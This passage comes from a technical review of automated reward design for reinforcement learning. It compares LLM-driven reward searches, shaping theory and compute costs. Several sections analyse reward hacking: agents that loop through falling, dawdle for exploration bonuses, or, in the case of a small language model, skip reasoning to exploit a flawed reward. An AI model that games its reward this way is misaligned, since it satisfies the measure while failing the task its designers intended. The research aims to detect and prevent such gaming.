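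The Explorer's version rewarded stillness only within 20 centimetres of the target. It also added a bonus for upward speed while the pot was still low and another for holding both handles equally closely. This new structure made the task learnable, but much of the gain came from tuning its values. The Guardian then changed only constants and capped the upward-speed bonus, and Chang and colleagues report a large jump in performance at this stage.

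The Evolver's final version includes an "efficiency bonus" that is supposed to discourage unnecessary hand movement, but the bonus uses the distance between the hands and the handles, which another term already rewards. As in the Eureka example, a term's label may not describe what the term does.

Chang and colleagues compared R²E with the human rewards, Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent on six Isaac Gym tasks and eight two-handed ones. All the automatic methods used the language model Qwen3-Max, and R²E's budget of 80 candidates matched that of the baselines. R²E had the highest average score on every task. On a scale where the bare task reward scores 0 and the human reward scores 1, its average over the Isaac Gym tasks was 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka.

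The cabinet-opening task alone accounts for more than half of R²E's average and about a third of Eureka's. On this task, the human reward scored 0.12 and R²E scored 1.00, which counts as 8.1 on the normalised scale. Without it, the order is the same but the differences are much smaller, with averages of 1.36 for R²E, 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.13 for Eureka.

On a task in which two hands pull the cap off a pen, one round of 16 candidates gave a success rate of 0.39, while five rounds of 4 gave 0.60. Two other tasks showed the same pattern. Spreading about the same number of training runs over more rounds therefore seems to help, but the roles may explain part of the gain, because the first round has none.

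### An agent that directs the search

In all these methods, a fixed program decides which earlier rewards the language model receives and what kind of change it should make. Li and colleagues argue that this wastes evidence. When they ran a tree search on seven two-handed tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Many had failed, and seeing those failures could have helped the model avoid the same mistakes.

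Their method, ARBO, gives these decisions to a language-model agent with access to files and a command line. The files hold the code, score, training curves and error messages of every candidate, along with the agent's own notes. In each round, the agent chooses what to read, writes down a diagnosis, and submits any number of new rewards. It cannot run the evaluation itself or change the recorded results. Under a rule the agent does not control, the program tells it to start afresh in the first five rounds, and again for up to five rounds whenever 20 rounds have passed without progress.

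Li and colleagues tested ARBO on ten two-handed tasks, four walking tasks, four traffic-light networks and a simulated power grid. The budget was 72 candidates for walking and 128 for everything else. They compared it with Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\* (which alternates between changing a reward's structure and tuning its numbers) and ShinkaEvolve, a general method for evolving programs. All of them used the model MiniMax-M2.7.

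On the two-handed tasks, ARBO reached an average success rate of 0.918, which is 29.9% above the baselines' average and 16% above the best baseline, Eureka. The advantage was largest on the power grid, where a controller has to keep electricity flowing for four simulated weeks. Controllers trained with ARBO's reward completed the most test scenarios, those trained with ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and the others completed none. On traffic lights, where delays provide feedback at every step, all methods performed about equally well.

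In ablations, removing the recorded results hurt performance more than removing the agent's notes. On the power grid, most of the gain disappeared without the instruction to start afresh, or when an ordinary coding agent replaced the whole system. The method also needs a strong language model. The search achieved almost nothing with a model that doesn't reason before it answers.

### Conflicting rankings

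Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested three of the same methods and ranked them differently.

| Method | Chang and colleagues: normalised average, six Isaac Gym tasks | Li and colleagues: success rate, ten two-handed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 0.792 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 0.655 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 0.707 |
| R²E | 2.49 | Not tested |
| ARBO | Not tested | 0.918 |

Of the three methods included in both tests, Eureka was the weakest in the first and the strongest in the second. The tests used different tasks and language models, and Li and colleagues also cut Eureka's candidates per round from 16 to 4, so a budget of 128 candidates allowed 32 rounds of feedback instead of 8. Given how much R²E gained from additional rounds, the extra rounds may explain much of Eureka's improvement.

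Luck may explain some of the rest. Li and colleagues report the highest score from any training run in a search, so their figures benefit from the same kind of luck as AutoRL's best trial. Chang and colleagues retrained the winners with five random seeds, which makes their scores more reliable, but another search might still have found a different winner. In both studies, the researchers' own method came first. The evidence that feedback over many rounds helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of organising the search.

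### Searching for observations as well

A good reward can't help an agent that lacks the information it needs. LIMEN, a method by Jaswal and colleagues, therefore writes two functions. One turns the simulator's raw state into the agent's observations, and the other calculates the reward.

LIMEN sorts its candidates into a grid by the number of observations and the size of the reward code, and keeps the best candidate in each cell, so a long, complicated solution doesn't displace a short one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes one new candidate at a time. The prompt changes with the success rate, from advice to redesign everything at 0% to advice to simplify above 90%.

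Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on five tasks of their own design, with 30 candidates per search. Three were grid worlds of increasing difficulty, in which the agent has to pick up objects and place them next to others. In the fourth, a four-legged robot has to stay in place while random forces push it, and in the fifth, a robot arm has to follow a moving target. The baselines were raw observations with a reward only for success, a search over rewards only, and a search over observations only. They then retrained the best candidate from each search with ten seeds.

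The joint search reached 99%, 99% and 85% on the three grid worlds, 48% on the four-legged robot and 45% on the arm. Searching only for rewards failed on the two harder grid worlds, reaching 19% and 1%, because the default observations did not show how the objects related to each other. Searching only for observations never succeeded on the arm, where the reward for success was too sparse.

The joint search was not always best. On the arm, it reached 45%, while the search for rewards alone reached 70%. The raw observations were already good enough there, so the joint search used part of its 30 candidates to redesign them unnecessarily. This agrees with the earlier finding that Eureka's performance dropped when it had to design rewards and observations together.

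The result on the hardest grid world also depends on luck in the search. Of five searches with different seeds, two found solutions with success rates of 76% and 69%, and three stayed below 10%. The published 85% comes from retraining the top solution from the best search.

LIMEN's revisions are hard to interpret because they can change several things at once. In an early version for the four-legged robot, the reward for staying in place applied only while the robot was upright. A later version removed this condition, and success rose from 32% to 55%. Jaswal and colleagues credit the new reward structure, but the same revision gave the robot new observations of its position.

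### Rewards for training a language model to reason

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to an agent that is itself a language model. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to solve the school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K benchmark. A larger model, Kimi K2, wrote the reward functions.

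The learning algorithm, GRPO, has the small model write four solutions to each problem. It subtracts the average of the four rewards from each solution's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Solutions with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards less likely. The total reward always included three fixed rewards, two for the format and one for the correct answer, and each candidate reward function added a fourth. Kimi K2 wrote ten candidates in each of five rounds and received a ranking of all earlier candidates before each new round.

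The researchers ranked candidates by F1, which combines precision and recall. They counted wrong answers as false positives and unreadable ones as false negatives, so every answer was either correct, a false positive or a false negative. F1 therefore always equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy, which makes it accuracy on a different scale. An F1 of 0.795 means that 66% of the answers were correct.

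The candidates' mean F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth, with a dip to 0.604 in the third. This is weak evidence that the feedback helped, because each round had only ten candidates, each trained once, and their scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.787. A single failure at the bottom of that range lowers a round's mean by more than 0.05, which exceeds the whole improvement.

The search did find useful rewards, as these results show:

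| Rewards added to the three fixed ones | F1 | Accuracy, required format | Accuracy, any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% | Not reported |
| Best single reward | 0.787 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Best three | 0.738 | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Five, one from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five chosen at random | 0.047 | 2.4% | Not reported |

Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that combined rewards are stronger than the best single one, but the difference is only 0.008. When they trained the best combination with three seeds, F1 ranged from 0.771 to 0.795, with a mean of 0.785, which is no better than the single reward. If answers in any format count, the three options are within one percentage point of each other. Most of the gain came from the first good reward.

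They also take the failure of the random combination as proof that the ranked feedback causes the gain. However, that combination included the worst reward in the pool, which scored 0.059 on its own, so the test shows that one bad reward can ruin a sum of five. A better control would have compared the search with 50 rewards written without feedback.

The worst reward gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning. The small model learned to skip the reasoning and write a number, and it got 1,270 of 1,319 problems wrong. Another reward, meant to prevent copying, subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared in the reasoning. The model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then had to guess the answer.

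The best single reward looks easy to exploit because it gives 3 points if the reasoning has at least three lines, whatever they contain. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore checked whether the trained model was padding its solutions. Correct solutions had 6.5 lines on average and wrong ones 5.5, and 63% of the lines in correct solutions contained arithmetic, compared with 51% in wrong ones. This makes simple padding unlikely, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't rule out subtler tricks.

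GRPO limits the damage such a reward can do. If all four solutions in a group have at least three lines, each gets the same 3 points, which cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. About nine in ten of the trained model's solutions were that long, so by the end of training the reward had little influence in most groups.

A more serious problem is that the researchers ranked the candidates on the GSM8K test problems and then reported the winners' scores on the same problems. Choosing the best of 50 candidates this way makes their scores somewhat too high. This bias can't explain a rise from 44% to 65%, but it matters for the small differences between the top rewards.

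### New terms and prior knowledge

A language model can add reward terms that nobody listed in advance. AutoRL could have found a better weight for the stillness term in the pot-lifting task, perhaps even zero, but it could not have limited that term to the area around the target or invented the bonus for upward speed. However, a language model guesses the numbers, which an optimiser such as CMA-ES is designed to find. The Guardian's success with constants suggests combining the two, as R\* does, although R\* had the lowest average in the tests of Li and colleagues.

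The studies don't show how much the new terms help compared with better weights for the old ones. Ma and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues did not run a numerical search over the weights of the human rewards with the same budget. L2R comes closest to this comparison, but it had no feedback. Dierkes and colleagues found that tuning weights can improve a hand-written reward considerably, so beating an untuned human reward is a fairly easy test.

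The results also depend on what the language model learned in training. In Sygkounas and colleagues' experiments on learning rules, the best rules written by GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, while those written by Claude 4.5 Opus scored between 0.37 and 0.47. A random mutation operator avoids this dependence but lacks the benefit of prior knowledge.

Some of that knowledge could come from the benchmarks themselves. Ma and colleagues removed the reward code from their prompts and point out that both benchmarks became public around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. The methods of 2026 use much newer models on the same benchmarks, whose human-written rewards have been online for years. These models may have learned the rewards in training, even if the prompt leaves them out.

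This would have little effect on the comparisons between methods, because all the methods in each study used the same model. It matters more for claims to have beaten human engineers, since a model that has memorized the engineers' reward can start from it. The pot-lifting task is some evidence against simple copying, because the first round of R²E produced no working reward even though the human reward was public and the model was from 2025 or later. New tasks such as those of Jaswal and colleagues are a cleaner test, because they have no published reward that the model could have memorized.

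## The objective that judges the reward, and how it can be gamed

A designer who uses automatic search must still state the goal, but in the true objective that ranks candidate rewards rather than in the reward itself. Mistakes in that objective are harder to notice. The outer loop keeps whichever reward leads to the highest score, even if the agent earned that score through behavior the designer forgot to rule out rather than by doing the task.

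### A humanoid that stands up and falls over

On Humanoid Standup, AutoRL produced different behaviour when it judged policies by height than when it judged them by the standard return. In Faust and colleagues' videos of the trained agents, only the SAC policy selected for standard return stood up fully, but it then kept falling over and getting up again. The policy selected for height rose to a crouch just above kneeling and stayed there.

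An engineer who wants a robot to stand up wouldn't accept a steady crouch or a loop of standing and falling. But the standard return adds up the reward for height over time and has no term for staying up without a break. Suppose a robot in such a loop spends 60% of an episode at 1.4 metres and the rest on the floor at 0.2 metres. Its average height is 0.92 metres, compared with 0.8 for a steady crouch, so the loop can earn a higher return if the penalties are small. An objective that took the highest point of the episode would have the same flaw, because the robot would only need to stand for a moment.

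A stricter test, such as standing for the last five seconds, would exclude the loop. But so few agents stood that nearly every trial would score 0, and a statistical model fitted to zeros predicts zero everywhere. A graded metric such as height avoids this problem.

A graded objective has no threshold that separates success from failure. A search can raise the score considerably without any agent completing the task, and in the height experiments no policy fully stood. Grading also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a reward that produces kneeling is a step towards one that produces standing. Faust and colleagues point out that height leads to the true goal in the limit, but their search stopped well short of that limit.

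### Wrong objectives and misleading rewards

The looping humanoid scored well on an objective that didn't capture the goal. Even with the right objective, a search can try a reward that makes the agent do worse on it, like the box-opening rewards that left the agent too little time to eat.

The outer loop can correct a misleading reward but not a wrong objective. If a reward leads an agent to open boxes all day, the agent has low fitness and the search drops that reward. Similarly, the arithmetic reward that trained a language model to skip its reasoning ranked last. When the objective is wrong, more trials make the problem worse because they give the search more chances to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason.

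*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a plausible fitness formula can go wrong. In its driving experiment, the formula gives up to 1 point for keeping to the target speed and path, and −1 for a collision. In a test with heavy traffic, a car trained with the paper's best reward lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average and scored 0.68, while a human driver completed all 1,000 and scored 0.75. The formula apparently averages over the steps driven, so a crash after 135 steps would lower the score by only about 0.01.

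Their formula for a running humanoid has the opposite fault. It gives the average forward speed if the robot stays up for all 1,000 steps, and 0 otherwise, so a fast runner that falls at step 999 scores less than a robot that barely shuffles forward.

### Letting people compare behaviours

A good fitness formula can be easier to write than a good reward. For walking, distance is an easy objective to write down, but it works badly as the training reward. Hazra and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the need for a fitness formula a chicken-and-egg problem, arguing that a designer who could write a good one could arguably write a good reward just as easily. Their argument is stronger for driving, where most people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

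REvolve therefore replaces the formula with human judgement:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a program trains an agent on each.
2. Ten people each watch 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better behaviour in each pair or call a tie, and tick boxes for what was good and what needs work.
3. The program turns these choices into ratings.
4. GPT-4 receives highly rated rewards together with the comments. It either changes one term of a reward or combines the best terms of two.
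5. The program divides the rewards into 13 groups, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. A new reward joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average.

The search runs for seven generations. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which every candidate starts at 1500. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

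After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A candidate rated 1600 gains about 8 points if it beats one rated 1400 and drops about 24 if it loses. People only have to say which of two videos is better, so they don't need to keep a consistent scale as the agents improve.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. They also ran Eureka with human feedback, and both methods with fitness formulas instead of people. A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies:

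| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Human expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

A human driver, included for comparison, scored 1586. The gap between REvolve with people and REvolve with a formula is a modest 46 to 72 points, which corresponds to winning 57% to 60% of comparisons. The researchers ran each search with only two random seeds.

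The gain from human feedback may not come from a better objective. REvolve with human feedback also scored higher on the handwritten formulas than the automatic version, which selected for those formulas directly. This is probably because GPT-4 received the evaluators' comments on what to fix, while in the automatic version it received only training statistics.

Human judges can also miss flaws. In half a minute of video, a car that crashes once an hour looks the same as one that never crashes, and selection can favour behaviour that only looks good. Rating a generation of 16 rewards also takes 200 comparisons, and at that rate AutoRL's 1,000 trials would need 12,500.

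### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Other remedies leave the objective unchanged and stop an added reward from misleading the agent. LIRPG and ordinary exploration bonuses lack this protection. For example, an agent with a bonus for unpredictable observations may stay forever in front of a television that shows random images.

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't cover such bonuses, which depend on what the agent has seen before and not just on its current state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, closed this gap with PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation). PBIM pays the bonus Fₜ as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes everything back. In an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, the last step brings

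−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by γ offsets the discounting, so the bonuses and the final charge sum to zero. At any step t, the remaining bonuses and the final charge sum to the negative of the bonuses received before t, adjusted for discounting. The next action can't change those earlier bonuses, so it can't change this sum or the ranking of actions.

PBIM thus guarantees that the set of optimal policies doesn't change, as long as the task has episodes that end and each bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far. Most exploration bonuses meet the second condition, but "empowerment" doesn't, because it rewards states according to what the agent could do from them later.

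*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can take a bonus back at any later time. The guarantee needs the same conditions, and the program must also take back each bonus exactly once, in full, and never before the agent has received it. The paper also proves that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies is equivalent to some version of GRM.

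They tested both methods in a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door and reach a goal. The bonus was largest for places the agent had rarely visited in the episode, which gave it a reason to delay reaching the goal. The table shows the average number of steps per episode after training, out of a maximum of 640, for two sizes of bonus. "Centred" versions first subtract the average bonus, so that the final deduction is close to zero on average.

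| Bonus | Size 0.02 | Size 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | Failed |
| Plain | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Failed | Failed |
| PBIM, centred | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, taken back after 1 step | Failed | 35.7 |
| GRM, after 1 step, centred | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, after 10 steps | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, after 10 steps, centred | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The successful corrections stopped the dawdling. But all the corrected versions have the same guarantee, and some never learned the task, so the guarantee doesn't predict whether an agent will learn.

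Forbes and colleagues explain that bonuses that cancel out can still help because the learner takes a while to discover the later deduction and explores in the meantime. In a policy gradient that uses complete returns, like the one in the derivation of LIRPG, a bonus corrected in this way would on average favour no action over another. PBIM and GRM therefore depend on the learner being slow to account for the deduction. With the smallest bonus tested, centred PBIM took longer to learn the task than the plain bonus, probably because the agent discovered too early that the bonus brought no net gain.

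### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires long exploration before the player scores, is a much harder test. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that agents trained with the exploration bonus RND never scored a point when PBIM was applied to it. The amount PBIM subtracts at the end of an episode grows exponentially with the episode's length. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a subtraction of 2.7 after 100 steps, but about 23,000 after 1,000. GRM worked best when it subtracted each bonus one step later, but still did worse than unmodified RND.

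They also tested PIES, an earlier method that gradually reduces the bonus to zero, in this case by the middle of training. Agents trained with it did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

The ADOPS method changes a bonus only when it would reverse a decision. It estimates future extrinsic reward and future bonuses separately. Suppose the current policy is expected to earn 10 points of extrinsic reward and 2 of bonus, a total of 12. Another action would earn 9 and 5, a total of 14, so the bonus makes a worse action look better. ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than 2, which brings the total just below 12. If the action earned 9 and 2.5, ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged. For actions at least as good as the current policy on extrinsic reward, it raises the bonus where necessary.

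ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods don't allow. The task needn't have episodes, and the bonus can take any form. Once training has converged, the optimal policies are guaranteed to be those of the original task, provided that the estimates are accurate and the learner never settles on a policy if changing a single action would be clearly better.

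Accurate estimates are hard to get in a game where the agent at first finds no extrinsic reward, because it has no evidence of which actions are better. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried ADOPES, which uses the plain bonus at the start, when exploration matters most, and then phases in the correction. ADOPES had the highest scores and was significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

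### Rewarding what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that PBIM cancels every bonus at the end of an episode, although what the agent learned in that episode is still useful in the next. They treat learning itself as the task. In a Bayes-adaptive problem, the state includes the agent's whole history h, and the potential Φ can measure how much the agent has found out:

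F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

Their first guarantee applies when an outer loop trains a learning algorithm for a range of tasks. A bonus of this form never changes which algorithm is best on average over those tasks, while a bonus of any other form changes it in at least one problem.

The second guarantee covers an ordinary agent learning one task. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, any policy that is optimal with the bonus eventually becomes arbitrarily close to optimal without it. The number of different levers the agent has tried is one such potential. A potential of this kind must eventually stop rising, and then it no longer favours one policy over another.

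Lidayan and colleagues tested this on the mountain-car task. A plain bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same distance was safe but didn't help, perhaps because the car lost points whenever it rolled back to gain momentum. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training doesn't penalise rolling back, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner with it.

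### What a guarantee rules out

Zheng and colleagues argue against requiring a guarantee that the reward preserves the optimal policy, because a limited agent may do better with a reward that changes it. In Sorg's fishing experiment, the best reward for an agent with a short lifetime penalised the most valuable food, which no reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in the long run could do.

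However, an agent that keeps this reward through a long life will go on avoiding fish even though it has time to profit from fishing. Lidayan and colleagues warn that more capable learning algorithms may get better at exploiting a flawed bonus, so a reward that is harmless with a weak learner may cause harm with a stronger one.

Bahrpeyma separates two questions: whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, and whether the shaped task is easier to learn. The theorems resolve the first under stated conditions, but there is much less theory on the second. The theorems apply directly only to rewards added to the task's own reward. A reward program like Eureka's replaces that reward, so without a separate proof there is no guarantee that a solution found with it also solves the original task.

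ADOPES and the bounded potentials are a reasonable compromise for agents that explore too little but have plenty of time, because they let the reward distort behaviour early but limit the distortion later. They don't help agents whose limits are permanent, such as a short life or a faulty model of the world. For these agents, testing trained agents against the true objective is more useful than a theorem about optimal policies, as long as the deployed agent has the same limits as the tested ones.

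All these guarantees take the extrinsic reward as given. If an agent earns the highest standard return by repeatedly falling over and getting up, a correction that preserves the optimal policy will also preserve that behavior.

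## What the search costs

Nearly all the cost of a reward search is the cost of training agents. Two formulas give a first estimate:

environment steps = trials × steps per trial

time = (trials / parallel workers) × length of one trial

Extra workers shorten the wait but leave the total amount of work unchanged.

For AutoRL's navigation robot, Chiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in each phase, 100 at a time. Each trial took 5 million steps and about 12 hours. The formulas give 5 billion steps and 5 days for the reward search, and the same for the search over network sizes. The researchers report 12 days for 1,000 agents, so either some workers were idle or the figure covers both phases. At five decisions per second, a real robot would need almost 12 days of driving for one trial and 32 years for the reward search.

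The table applies the model to other searches. Machine time is the number of runs times the length of one run, without dividing by the number of workers.

| Search | Training runs | Steps per run | Total steps | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, boxes world | 10.8 million | 10,000 | 108 billion | – |
| AutoRL, navigation, reward phase | 1,000 | 5 million | 5 billion | 12,000 hours |
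| AutoRL, humanoid with SAC | 1,000 | 2 million | 2 billion | – |
| AutoRL, humanoid with PPO | 1,000 | 158 million | 158 billion | – |
| LIRPG, one Atari game | 1 | 50 million | 50 million | – |
| LIRPG, one Atari game, 24 settings | 24 | 50 million | 1.2 billion | – |
| Joint tuning, humanoid with PPO (Dierkes and colleagues) | 133 | 5.2 million | 0.7 billion | 216 hours |
| Language model, two-handed tasks (Li and colleagues) | 128 | – | – | 128 hours |
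| Language model, power grid (Li and colleagues) | 128 | 10,240 | 1.3 million | 23 hours |
| Language model, arithmetic (Ahmadi and colleagues) | 50 | – | – | 40 hours |

The number of steps alone is a poor measure of how much computation a search takes. The exhaustive search of 2009 took 108 billion steps, but each was only a small table update. On the power grid, 10,240 training steps and the evaluation took 11 minutes, partly because the simulator has to calculate the flow of electricity through the grid at every step. Evaluation can also take more steps than training. Each grid controller is tested on 16 scenarios of up to 8,064 steps, so one that survived them all would use over 12 times as many steps in testing as in training.

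### The price of a second gradient

LIRPG needs no more environment steps than plain A2C, but each update takes more computation. A plain update runs the policy network forwards and backwards once. LIRPG does this a second time at the new weights. It needs about as much computation again to work out how each action's probability responds to the resulting gradient, and a similar amount for a reward network of similar size. By this rough count, a LIRPG update takes four times as much computation as a plain one. If running the game takes up half of a plain agent's training time, a LIRPG run takes about 2.5 times as long.

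That is far less than AutoRL's 1,000 runs, but tuning LIRPG for each task removes much of the advantage. Trying 24 settings on all 15 Atari games takes 18 billion steps for one seed.

LIRPG needs little extra memory, mainly for a second set of policy weights and the reward network. Differentiating through many updates needs much more. A policy with a million weights takes 4 megabytes, so storing a copy for each of 5,000 updates takes 20 gigabytes, not counting the network's intermediate results. The lifetime method of 2020 differentiates through only five updates, which take 20 megabytes by the same count.

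### Graphics cards and API fees

On the ten two-handed tasks of Li and colleagues, training and scoring one candidate took 60 minutes on average, from 23 minutes for the fastest task to 134 for the slowest. A search with 128 candidates would therefore take about 128 hours, or 32 hours with one candidate training on each of the machine's four graphics cards.

The language model adds little to this cost. ARBO's agent, which keeps rereading the records of earlier trials, reads about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) per candidate and writes 22,000. Eureka reads about 4,000 and writes 3,500. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) prices a graphics card at $0.50 an hour and its language model at about $0.29 per million tokens. At those prices, 128 hours of training cost $64, ARBO's tokens about $7 and Eureka's less than 30 cents. Li and colleagues used a different model, so these figures are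 rough, but they support the researchers' choice to measure budgets in candidates.

Fees can grow much larger. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to tune the learning settings of GRPO while keeping the reward fixed. A general coding agent that kept its whole conversation in context cost $3,545 in fees over four tasks, while a fixed workflow that called a model only for specific decisions cost $48. Training took thousands of card-hours per task with either method.

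In the workflow that used less computation, a language model also checked the learning curves every 15 minutes and could stop a run that seemed unlikely to beat the best one so far. It stopped 62% of the runs, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the computation. Early stopping is riskier in a search for rewards. Faust and colleagues noticed that some of AutoRL's agents peaked only very late in training, after the baselines had levelled off.

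### What faster simulators have changed

In 2018, each of AutoRL's navigation agents took about 116 steps per second. Newer simulators such as Brax run many copies of a robot at once on a graphics card. Based on the budgets and times Dierkes and colleagues report, their PPO agents took about 2,700 steps per second per card on Ant and 900 on Humanoid. The tasks differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the speedup.

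Seo and colleagues took 15 minutes to train a humanoid to walk. At that speed, 1,000 trials would take 250 hours on one GPU or two and a half hours on 100. A search on the scale of AutoRL no longer needs a large company's computers if the task has a fast simulator.

Many tasks don't have a fast simulator. Li and colleagues' power-grid and traffic simulators ran on ordinary processors, and simulating 40 episodes for each candidate reward function took an hour on the largest traffic network. When the agent is a language model, running and training the model takes most of the time, so a faster simulator hardly helps.

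### EvoNav: cheap scores before full training

Another way to save is to improve candidates with cheap tests before training any agent fully. Zhao and colleagues did this for a robot that has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 walking people. A language model writes eight candidate rewards, which go through three stages:

1. Recorded paths, ten rounds: the program takes 100 scenes with ten recorded paths each. At every moment, a fixed rule ranks the paths by success, progress and collisions, and the candidate's accumulated reward gives a second ranking. The candidate's score is the average rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The language model uses the scores to write the next generation.
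2. Short training, 16 rounds: a small policy trains on each candidate for 8,000 steps. The language model then revises the code according to measures such as success rate, path length and distance from people.
3. Full training, three rounds: a full policy trains on each candidate for 10 million steps, and the model revises the code again.

According to the paper, only a small subset of candidates reaches full training, but its algorithm runs full training for all eight in each of three rounds, for a total of 24 full runs. The saving comes from limiting full training to three rounds, not from dropping weak candidates.

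| Reward | Training steps spent on the search | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0 | 89.4% | 7.9% |
| After recorded paths | 0 | 90.1% | 7.6% |
| After short training | 1 million | 92.9% | 5.9% |
| After full training | 241 million | 93.2% | 4.5% |

Most of the gain in success rate came from the short training runs. The last stage used more than 99% of the steps and raised the success rate by 0.3 percentage points, less than the reported spread of 0.6. But it cut collisions by about a quarter, which matters for a robot among people.

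It is less clear how well scores that take little compute predict the result of full training. Zhao and colleagues treat a rank correlation above 0.5 between stages as a sign of useful guidance, but they publish no measured correlation. Instead they show that the candidates' performance has a similar distribution in each stage. This doesn't establish that the same candidates perform best in each stage, because shuffling their ranks would leave the distribution unchanged. The table is better evidence, since rewards revised with short runs also worked in full ones.

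Recorded paths can show whether a reward matches the goal, but not whether an agent can learn from it. In Sorg's work on optimal rewards, a penalty for eating fish was the best reward for agents with short lives, but a test on recorded paths would have rejected it. Training for 8,000 steps instead of 10 million also favours rewards that work quickly. DEHB, the optimiser that Dierkes and colleagues used, is less prone to this because its shortest runs are a ninth of the full length.

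Zhao and colleagues report that EvoNav used 9.2 card-hours in total and cost $4.81. They compare it with CARD, an earlier method that also filters candidates before training but fully trains every one that passes. CARD used 36 card-hours and cost $18.02, and training with its reward gave a success rate of about 91%. EvoNav used ten times as many tokens as CARD, but these cost only 21 cents.

### Rewards or learning settings?

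A designer could instead use the whole budget to tune the learning settings. With equal budgets for both searches, Faust and colleagues usually got more from tuning the reward, and Dierkes and colleagues usually got more from tuning the learning settings.

Dierkes and colleagues recommend tuning the learning settings and the reward weights together, and the number of runs needed supports this. With SAC and the plain task score as the objective, the joint search matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget of 80 full runs, even though it had more numbers to set, and then kept improving. The extra gain can be small, though. For the robot arm that wipes a table, tuning the learning settings alone raised the score from 101 to 132 out of a possible 142, and tuning the reward weights as well raised it to 136.

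They also tried an objective that subtracts the standard deviation of an agent's scores from their mean, which needs no extra training. On the humanoid with SAC, a joint search with this objective reduced the variation in distance from 12% to 1% of the mean, and the median distance rose slightly, from 6,033 to 6,103.

Later work on language models confirms that the settings matter when the reward stays the same. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small changes to the learning rate or PPO-style clipping can greatly affect the result, and that a search improved on the settings recommended in a standard recipe. Fang and colleagues changed the settings during training and scored 42.6% on questions about scientific papers, compared with 39.0% for the best of eight fixed settings from a grid. Neither study searched over rewards, so they don't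 show whether searching over rewards or over settings is the better use of compute.

Researchers searching for reward code have mostly avoided the question. Li and colleagues, for example, trained every candidate with the benchmark's published learning settings. The numbers inside the reward code need tuning too. Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, had a language model write programs with the numbers left blank, and an optimiser filled them in before scoring. In a game where a team must keep a river clean, one program scored −0.10 with the model's own numbers, the worst of the proposals, and 0.58 after tuning, the best. A search without tuning discarded that program and ended with a score of 0.48.

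For K programs with B tests each, the cost is

K × (cost of one proposal + B × cost of one test)

In Gallego's experiments, a test takes seconds and a proposal can take minutes, so running 100 tests per program is practical. In a reward search, each test is a training run, and tuning 128 rewards this way would take 12,800 runs. With only 128 runs, a designer could tune just eight rewards with 16 runs each. When tests are slow, Gallego recommends an optimiser that needs fewer of them.

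### What a fair comparison must count

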